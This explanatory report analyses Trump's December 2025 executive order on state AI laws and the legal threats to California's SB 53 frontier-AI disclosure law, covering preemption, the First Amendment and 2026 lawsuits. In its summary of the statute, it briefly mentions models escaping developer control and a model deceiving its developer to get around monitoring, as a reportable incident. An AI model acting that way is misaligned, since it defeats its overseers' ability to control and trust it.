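# Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws and California's SB 53

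## What SB 53 requires, and the draft order that criticized it

Executive Order 14365, which President Donald Trump signed on December 11, 2025, directs federal agencies to act against state laws on artificial intelligence (AI) that the administration considers too burdensome. The order does not mention SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, but a draft that leaked three weeks earlier criticized the law without naming it. Under the signed order, federal officials can still sue over SB 53, put it on a list of "onerous" state laws, withhold broadband money, or try to displace it with a federal disclosure standard.

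SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, succeeded SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and then convened a working group to propose a policy for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It made California the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency, and Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes.

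### The provisions of SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

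The duties depend on a narrow definition of "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover job losses, biased hiring software or defamatory chatbots.

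A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety plan, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the precautions it takes at those thresholds, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the plan every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

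The California Legislature left the substance of the plan to the company. No clause sets an acceptable level of risk or lets a state official block a model's release. This part of the law requires a company to follow the rules it sets for itself, whether they are lax or strict. SB 53 is therefore mostly a disclosure law, which affects the legal case against it.

The second published document is the transparency report, due no later than the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must state the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A company that already publishes this information in a "system card", the technical document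 that usually accompanies a new model, need not write a separate report. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why.

Other information goes to the state in confidence. A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The California Legislature listed four kinds of incident:

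- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to model weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

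Only the last of these can occur before anyone is harmed. Large developers also send the Office a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These reports are exempt from California's public records law.

The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for reporting, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or that it has broken SB 53. The protection covers reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or responsible people inside the company. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and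 convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, scaled to severity, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. It applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company above the computing threshold has duties under the act but faces no fine under this clause. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. That is hard to call ruinous, although violations can add up and the cost of writing the required documents is separate.

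The California Legislature also anticipated conflict with the federal government. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it or that it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The preemption clause changes little, since valid federal law would prevail without it. The severability clause is more useful in practice because it keeps the other duties in force if a court strikes one down.

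SB 53 also lets developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, even if it does not require any report to California. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard complies with California's incident rules for as long as it does so, and violates SB 53 if it falls short. The Office does not have to designate a standard, and following one does not replace the published safety plan or the transparency report. Federal officials who wanted a lighter standard to govern would have to override the state law outright, because a standard lighter than California's would not qualify.

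### Preemption, and two failures in Congress

Preemption is the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause, which makes the US Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by saying in a statute that states may not impose certain rules on companies, or by implication, as when a company could not obey both the federal and the state rule. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only with authority that Congress has granted.

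An executive order announces policy and instructs executive branch officials, not state legislatures or AI companies. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, wrote that Congress can undoubtedly preempt some state AI laws, but that a president generally cannot do so alone and the November draft did not purport to. "Generally" leaves room for cases in which a statute already gives an agency the power to displace state rules and the president tells the agency to use it. Even then, courts are more reluctant to find state laws preempted by a regulation than by a statute, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation* (2025). So the administration's first choice was an act of Congress, which it twice failed to get in 2025.

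The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, in the tax and spending package that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The House passed it. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, championed it in the Senate, where much of the opposition came from his own party. Some Republicans thought their states already had valuable AI rules, and some objected to putting internet grants at risk, Axios (2025) reported. The grants came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for high-speed internet. In the final drafts, according to Bullock, only states that accepted a share of $500 million in new BEAD money would have risked their existing funds.

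The softened moratorium still failed. Its opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog. Cruz reached a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws, but the deal collapsed. Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025.

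The vote removed one provision from one bill, and in the autumn supporters tried to attach preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress treats as obligatory. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) cites sources who said that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the drive, which targeted regulation in New York and California. California already had such a law by then, because Newsom had signed SB 53 in September.

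Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, again objected. On December 2, Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported that Democrats, several Republican lawmakers and some governors had fiercely opposed the measure. The negotiated text of the bill, whose release MeriTalk covered, contained no preemption clause.

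### The November draft

While that effort was still under way, the White House prepared a way to act without Congress. On November 19, 2025, several news outlets obtained a six-page draft executive order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI ...", and the newsletter Transformer published the full text. A White House official told Reuters that talk of unannounced orders was speculation (*Trump considering executive order to preempt state AI laws*, 2025).

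The opening section of the draft singled out two states. It accused Colorado of pushing AI models toward false results through a law on "algorithmic discrimination". It said California had enacted a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" that rested on the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might "pose significant catastrophic risk". The draft did not give the California bill's number, but the description fits SB 53, and the phrase "pose significant catastrophic risk" comes from the bill's findings. There it refers to models that smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, may build in the future, and for which the California Legislature thought more legislation might be needed. About the models that SB 53 does regulate, the legislators wrote of a "concern" that advanced systems could have dangerous capabilities unless developers took care. That is still a judgment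 about the future, so the charge of speculation is partly fair, but it fits the safety plans better than the incident reports, most of which a company files only after someone has died or been hurt.

The draft also blamed such laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", as quoted in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025). Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, for instance by imposing rules that established firms can afford and newcomers cannot. The thresholds in SB 53 count against the charge, because a start-up that trains smaller models has no duties under the frontier rules, and one that crosses the computing threshold with modest revenue has only the lighter duties. A stronger version of the argument is that the law favors the leaders over later entrants.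 The legislators themselves found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law required relatively little new work from them, while a later entrant whose revenue grew past $500 million would have to build the same apparatus from scratch. Whether that is capture or good practice written into law depends on how valuable one thinks the frameworks are.

Prominent Democrats and Republicans criticized the draft as too close to industry and contrary to federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states, according to Crowell & Moring. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected on legal grounds, as Hendrix reported: "The President cannot preempt state laws through an executive order, full stop."

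The order then stalled for three weeks. Ghavi, Glucksman and Katsuki (2025), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Challenging State AI Laws*, attributed the delay to the last push on the defense bill, while Mintz's *Federal Takeover of AI Governance?* (2025) pointed to reported opposition in Congress, including from Republicans. These explanations could both be right. Trump signed a revised version nine days after Scalise gave up on the defense bill. DeSantis responded that Florida "has a right to do this" and would continue with its own AI proposals.

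The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), omits the draft's sentence about California and its line about regulatory capture. Colorado's law is the only remaining example. The administration has not publicly explained the change. Lawyers at Mintz inferred that the revisions as a whole were meant to blunt objections to the draft, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

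The omission is weak evidence that anyone meant to spare SB 53. At the signing ceremony, Trump said AI companies should not have to "go to California, New York, and various other places" for approvals (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*), although SB 53 requires no approval. In a television interview the next day, summarized by Ghavi and colleagues, Sacks was unsure whether the Justice Department would challenge the California and New York laws, and called Colorado's "probably the most excessive."

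The deleted sentence was also in the statement of purpose, which gives no instructions. The signed order kept, word for word, two instructions from the draft that fit a disclosure law. One directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The other directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. When Bullock read that second passage in November, he thought of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill on frontier models.

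## What the signed order says, and how a lawsuit against SB 53 would be argued

An executive order cannot strike down a state law, so the danger to SB 53 depends on what Trump told each agency to do and whether courts would uphold the agencies' actions. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, estimated that deleting the sentence about California had changed SB 53 from a "virtually certain" target to a "merely probable" one.

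### The order's instructions

Trump made three complaints about state laws in section 1 of the order, which the Federal Register printed in full. He said that fifty separate regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. He also said that state laws increasingly force companies to build ideological bias into their models, citing Colorado's law, the only one the order names. His third complaint was that state laws sometimes "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders." The bias complaint has nothing to do with SB 53. The other two could apply to it, although its computing threshold excludes most start-ups.

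Section 2 of the order is a single sentence that commits the United States to global AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework." Later sections use that sentence as the standard for state laws, but it doesn't define what counts as a burden, so officials can decide for themselves whether SB 53 conflicts with it.

Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days to create the AI Litigation Task Force, a Justice Department team whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The Task Force may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful" in the Attorney General's judgment, which could include a free speech claim. It may use the Commerce Department's evaluation of state laws "if appropriate", but it need not wait for it. The evaluation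 was due 60 days after the deadline for creating the Task Force. The Justice Department could therefore sue over SB 53 even if Commerce never listed it. It would still need a legal claim, because a state law is not invalid merely for conflicting with a president's policy.

The wording closest to SB 53 is in section 4. Commerce must identify laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs, and laws that may force AI companies to "disclose or report information" in ways that violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. SB 53 requires disclosure and reporting, and because of the word "may," Commerce can list it without deciding whether it is unconstitutional. Commerce must also list "onerous" laws that conflict with the order's policy, and it can do so without making any constitutional judgment. A listing does not affect SB 53's validity, but under section 5 it can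 cost a state broadband money.

Section 6 also fits SB 53, because it concerns a federal disclosure standard that would override state rules. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must open a proceeding to consider such a standard within 90 days after Commerce publishes its list, but does not have to adopt one. Section 7 fits poorly, because it concerns state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs, and SB 53 does not regulate outputs. The section requires the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts such laws.

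Bullock noted that commentators paid much attention to the exemptions in section 8(b). These cover child safety, computing and data center infrastructure (other than general permitting reforms), state governments' own purchase and use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined." Frontier safety is not on the list, although officials could add it under the last heading. Adding it would not protect SB 53 from a lawsuit, because the exemptions limit only the legislative proposal that two White House advisers must prepare for Congress, not the sections on lawsuits and funding. Under section 9, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so California could not ask a court to enforce the exemptions.

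### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred from this power a rule, called the dormant Commerce Clause, that states may not discriminate against interstate trade or unduly burden it, even where Congress has passed no law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that some state AI laws break this rule. Bullock presumes that section 3 of the order refers to that argument.

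Applied to SB 53, the argument would run roughly as follows. A developer that trains one model and offers it nationwide cannot practically manage catastrophic risk differently in California and Texas, so California's rules shape its conduct everywhere. New York has a similar law, and if more states follow, each with its own definitions and deadlines, the combined burden will fall on national commerce while the benefit to Californians remains speculative.

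The Supreme Court considered a comparable complaint in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, and most of the affected farms were in other states. The producers said that California was effectively regulating those farms. The Court rejected a general rule against state laws with such effects and left the ban in place. Bullock reads Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion to mean that a state law is generally safe unless it purposely discriminates against out-of-state economic interests. SB 53 applies the same thresholds to every developer, and several of the largest are Californian, so a discrimination claim would be hard to make.

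Critics of state AI laws therefore prefer an older precedent, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which gives the administration its best argument under the Commerce Clause. Under *Pike*, even a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is invalid if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits." The Court did not overrule *Pike* in *Ross*, and four justices would have let the pork producers try to prove such a burden.

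But the law in *Pike* was very different from SB 53. Arizona had required growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes in the state, for the benefit of the state's growers, and the Court expressly distinguished that rule from safety legislation. Andreessen Horowitz's argument depends on the claim that the state AI laws are unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock calls this a policy judgment, and Gorsuch wrote in *Ross* that such choices usually belong to "the people and their elected representatives." The burden also looks modest. Pork producers had to change how they housed their animals, whereas SB 53 mostly requires documents of a kind that the leading developers were already publishing. The patchwork argument would be stronger if two states imposed contradictory duties, but if the duties merely overlap, a company can satisfy both by publishing the fullest version.

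It is unsettled whether the Justice Department could bring this claim without a company as a plaintiff. The federal government has some interest in open trade, and in *In re Debs* (1895) the Supreme Court let it sue to end a strike that was blocking interstate railways. A developer would be a more conventional plaintiff because it could show what compliance costs.

### Compelled disclosure

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak as well as a right to speak, and companies have both. When a state makes a company publish something, the result often depends on how strictly the court reviews the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards:

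- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and laws rarely survive.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, which is roughly speech connected with a sale or another transaction. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
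- The *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial." The duty must be reasonably related to a substantial state interest and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

Courts used to review most factual disclosure rules for businesses under the lenient *Zauderer* test. That became less certain after *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring crisis pregnancy centers to make disclosures about their services. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the required statements touched on abortion, a controversial subject. Companies can now argue that even a true statement falls outside the test if its subject is controversial enough. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, judges have accepted this argument even for scientific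 disputes, and struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It blocked a state law requiring social media companies to report how they moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges held that these reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. But they suggested that a state could require a company to disclose its existing moderation policies. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, also in 2024, the court blocked a California law that required online businesses to report the risks their products posed to children and their plans to reduce those risks. The judges objected that businesses had to "opine" on harm.

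The most informative ruling for SB 53 came on November 9, 2026, in a case about two California climate laws. A divided Ninth Circuit panel let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The panel treated these reports as commercial speech because they were factual and useful to investors. It upheld the requirement under intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether *Zauderer* applied, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). But it found that requiring companies to report emissions by suppliers and customers, or to publish reports on climate-related financial risk, probably violates the First Amendment. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk reports required companies to predict uncertain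 conditions and express value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject, within a framework the state prescribed. The ruling is preliminary, and WilmerHale expects further review.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The same court is now considering a challenge to AB 2013, a disclosure law about AI that took effect on the same day as SB 53. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. It must cover 12 topics, including the sources of the data, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, takes the company's trade secrets without compensation, and is unconstitutionally vague.

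District Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026 to block the law while the case proceeds. He reasoned that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help the public compare models on the market. He seemed inclined to consider them factual and uncontroversial, but he chose intermediate scrutiny over *Zauderer*, which the Supreme Court has applied only to misleading advertising. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his finding that the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry did not meet its burden. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that he still saw "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" for xAI once there is more evidence.

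On appeal, xAI wants strict scrutiny and says rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. California answers that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, sided with the state on the standard of review, arguing in its brief for relaxed review of laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). At the November 18 hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The judges had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case,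 and AB 2013 remains in force.

A narrow ruling, or one based on trade secrets or vagueness, would have little effect on SB 53, but a broad ruling that AI disclosure laws must survive strict scrutiny could endanger it and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes this risk, although two opponents of the suit quoted there think xAI will probably lose. The climate ruling supports their prediction, because training data is a fact about the company's own product, much as direct emissions are a fact about its own operations.

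### SB 53's safety plans and incident reports

SB 53's published safety plans are harder to classify than training data. A challenger would compare them with the climate-risk reports. A large developer must explain how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, as the California Legislature defines it. Experts disagree about how likely such catastrophes are, and the White House called the idea speculative in its November draft. A company that agreed with the White House would still have to publish a plan organized around the risk. The plan must also cover models that the company uses only internally. Because no customer can buy those models, that part of the plan has a weaker connection with any transaction.

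California could reply that a safety plan describes the company's own practices. The state does not tell the developer what level of risk to accept, and a company that considers catastrophe unlikely may say so and set its thresholds accordingly. Requiring such a plan resembles requiring companies to disclose their existing policies, which the judges in *X Corp.* seemed willing to allow. The information is also useful to investors and business customers, who could lose a lot if a developer mishandled a dangerous model.

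Both comparisons seem partly right, and a court could rule differently on different duties. How a company protects its model weights, or whether it hires outside assessors, is a plain fact about its operations. The summary of catastrophic-risk assessments in each transparency report involves more prediction and is probably the most vulnerable disclosure SB 53 requires. If a court struck it down, the severability clause would help California keep the rest. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit left a similar severability question to the trial judge, and the answer could decide whether the surviving emissions rules stay in force.

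The incident reports are easier to defend. Theft of model weights that leads to a death is an event, and reporting it requires little opinion. The state's interest in learning of an emergency is also more immediate than an investor's interest in emissions. Because the reports are confidential, no reader could mistake the state's message for the company's. But a report that no buyer or investor sees is harder to call commercial speech, and confidentiality does not remove the First Amendment problem, since the child-safety reports that the court blocked in *NetChoice* were confidential too. The incident category that depends most on judgment is a model's deception of its developer, since the company must decide whether the episode shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The regular summaries of risk from internal use, which also go to the state in confidence, are closer to the *NetChoice*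 reports and more vulnerable to challenge than the incident reports.

The Justice Department would have difficulty bringing a compelled-speech claim itself, because the right belongs to the developers. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), a federal appeals court held that the Attorney General could not sue a city for violating its residents' constitutional rights without authority from Congress. That decision does not bind courts in California, but it shows why the department would prefer to support a company's suit. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department did this in Minnesota, filing in support of xAI's challenge to a ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. xAI's claim there rests on the First Amendment.

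In the Minnesota case, the judge refused xAI a preliminary injunction in September 2026, mainly because the company had waited about three months after the law passed before suing, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, so a developer that asked for emergency relief now would have to explain a much longer wait.

### Preemption by federal rules

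The Justice Department can bring a preemption claim without a company as plaintiff. It regularly sues states on the ground that federal law overrides theirs, as it did over Arizona's immigration law in *Arizona v. United States* (2012). The difficulty in suing over SB 53 is finding a federal rule that conflicts with it.

When Trump signed the order, no federal regulation required frontier developers to publish safety plans or report critical incidents. The nearest precedent came under President Joe Biden, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to use the Defense Production Act to make developers report to it. Even if the bureau revived that plan, a company could report to both governments, so the two duties would not necessarily conflict. SB 53 also lets developers redact material that would endanger national security, which removes one likely source of conflict.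 Bullock expected the Task Force to find "slim pickings" until agencies wrote new rules, and noted that affected companies with a good preemption claim could already have sued.

It therefore matters whether Congress has given the FCC any authority over AI, expressly or by implication. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, has said that the agency was "taking a look" at whether the Communications Act does so. The act gives the FCC authority over telecommunications services, which AI models are not. One could argue that the FCC has authority over AI models because people use them over the communications networks it oversees, but people use online banking over those networks too. The FCC had never before claimed significant authority over AI development.

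Recent Supreme Court decisions make a creative reading harder to defend. Judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute, and they expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Even Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preempting state AI laws, called an FCC attempt to do so "a Quixotic exercise in futility", as Bullock reported.

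The FTC has a better claim to authority over AI companies, because it can stop unfair or deceptive practices at most businesses and write rules defining those practices. The kind of policy statement section 7 requires generally cannot preempt a state law, although a company or the Justice Department could cite it in court. Bullock found no case of the FTC using the ban on deception to preempt a state consumer protection or civil rights law. To use the ban against SB 53, the agency would have to show that publishing an accurate safety plan, or reporting an accident to the state, deceives consumers. The FTC could more naturally target a company that publishes a plan and ignores it, and that company would also be violating SB 53.

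## What federal agencies and Congress did in 2026

Trump gave most of the agencies until March 11, 2026 to act. The Justice Department had an earlier deadline and met it, then joined a company's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law. The other agencies fell behind. As of early December, nobody appears to have sued over SB 53, and no agency appears to have withheld money from California because of it.

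### The Task Force and the Colorado case

The Attorney General created the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, one day before the deadline. The founding memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats the order's grounds for suing and names no state law. The Attorney General or a designee chairs the group, whose members come from the department's leadership offices, the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division. They consult White House advisers about which state laws to challenge.

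On April 9, xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, which was due to take effect on June 30. The act would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and student admissions. On April 24, the Justice Department moved to join the suit on xAI's side. The motion was the first federal attempt under the order to invalidate a state AI law, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

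Commentators usually attribute this case to the Task Force, but Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that the department did not answer when reporters asked whether the suit was part of the work under the order. The heads of the Civil Division and the Civil Rights Division both spoke for the department, though the memo does not list the Civil Rights Division as a member of the Task Force. Whether the case belongs to the Task Force makes little difference to California, because the department can sue without one.

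According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), Colorado's act violates the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which restricts how states may treat people differently by race or sex. The department objected that the act made companies prevent even unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex, but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs.

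That argument would not apply to SB 53, which has neither feature. SB 53 does distinguish between companies by computing power and revenue, but courts review such economic distinctions very leniently. xAI's own complaint also relied on the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause and vagueness, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. A developer could try any of those arguments against SB 53, but none of them appears in the department's announcement of its Colorado claim.

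No court has decided whether the Colorado act is constitutional. On the day the department stepped in, it joined xAI and Colorado's Attorney General, Phil Weiser, in asking the court to suspend the deadlines because state legislators might soon replace the act. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that his order protects companies from penalties for violations until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, writing on the Washington Legal Foundation's blog (WLF, 2026), counted this as the Task Force's first win, which is generous because Colorado had consented to the pause.

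Colorado's legislators replaced the act with SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14 and which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It instead gives consumers information and certain rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The enforcement pause also covers the new law, according to LawFuel, and McDermott, in *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, expected both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge it.

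It is hard to say how much of this the administration caused. Colorado had postponed the act in August 2025, before Trump signed the order, so federal pressure probably sped up a retreat that was already under way. Colorado also gave up little by pausing its act, because no company had to comply with it yet. California would give up more with a similar pause, because developers have had to comply with SB 53 since January 1.

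### The missing Commerce list

The Commerce Department was supposed to publish its evaluation of "onerous" state laws by March 11. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* says the department published it that day and named SB 53, AB 2013, Colorado's act and New York's RAISE Act. Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026) also reported a March 11 release.

The claim that the evaluation was released on March 11 is wrong. In late April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* listed the evaluation among three tasks that agencies had not completed or publicly announced. A June 22 commentary in WLF also described it as unpublished. The commentary was slightly out of date, since it still expected Polis to sign a bill he had signed in May, but it was clearly written after March 11. No reliable report of a later publication seems to have appeared. The "findings" on AI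 Law Wiki closely follow the criteria in Trump's order, and March 11 was its deadline for the evaluation, so someone probably mistook the order's plan for a published evaluation.

SB 53 would still be an obvious candidate for a list. Even if it were listed, California's rules would remain enforceable unless a court intervened, which could take months or years, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* advised companies.

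The delay has held up the Federal Communications Commission. The FCC has 90 days to open its proceeding on a disclosure standard, starting when Commerce publishes the list, so it has no deadline yet. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, could presumably ask for public comment on his own initiative, but he would have to defend the agency's doubtful authority over AI without a Commerce finding to cite.

### The FTC's proposed statement

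The Federal Trade Commission also missed its March 11 deadline for the policy statement on truthful AI outputs. In April a spokesman told Axios that the statement would come out "very soon." The commissioners later approved a proposal 2 to 0 and opened it for public comment until July 31.

In its announcement, the FTC (2026) argues that a company that distorts its model's answers for an undisclosed ideological purpose may be deceiving customers, who reasonably expect objectivity and accuracy. It argues that a state law that pushes companies to do this would conflict with federal law and be "impliedly preempted" to that extent. The commissioners gave Colorado's AI Act as their example, even though Polis had already signed its replacement.

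Massachusetts, California and 19 other jurisdictions filed comments in a joint letter (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026). Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argued that the FTC cannot displace state AI laws that Congress has left alone. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version.

If adopted unchanged, the proposal would have little effect on SB 53, which does not regulate outputs. The announcement contains no theory that would cover safety disclosures.

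### How much broadband money California could lose

Section 5 of the order directed Commerce to make states with listed AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds under BEAD, the federal broadband program. These funds are the money left after a state has paid for its planned network construction. Early headlines suggested that California could lose about $1.8 billion, but that is roughly the state's whole BEAD allocation, including construction money that the order does not affect.

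The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, allocated California about $1.86 billion in 2023. On August 31, 2026, the administration formally notified the state of a $1.42 billion award to connect 270,000 homes and businesses, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026). That leaves about $0.44 billion, roughly a quarter of the allocation.

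Even that is probably an upper limit. On September 3, NTIA announced another construction round, which it calls a "true-up," for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. The round will draw on the roughly $21 billion left over nationally. *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported an outside estimate that it would cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. If the round took the same share of California's remainder, about $0.25 billion to $0.32 billion would be left. The real figure depends on how many locations in California qualify, and NTIA's tentative count of locations nationwide was less than half the number used in that estimate. But the AI condition probably cannot reach any money that moves into construction.

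In the second part of Section 5, which has attracted little reporting, Trump told all federal agencies to review their discretionary grants, those for which officials have some choice over recipients and terms. Where the law allows, agencies may require a state not to pass conflicting AI laws, or to promise not to enforce existing ones while it receives the money. This could eventually affect more money than the BEAD remainder, but the amount depends on which programs agencies choose and what Congress specified for each.

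### Condition 50
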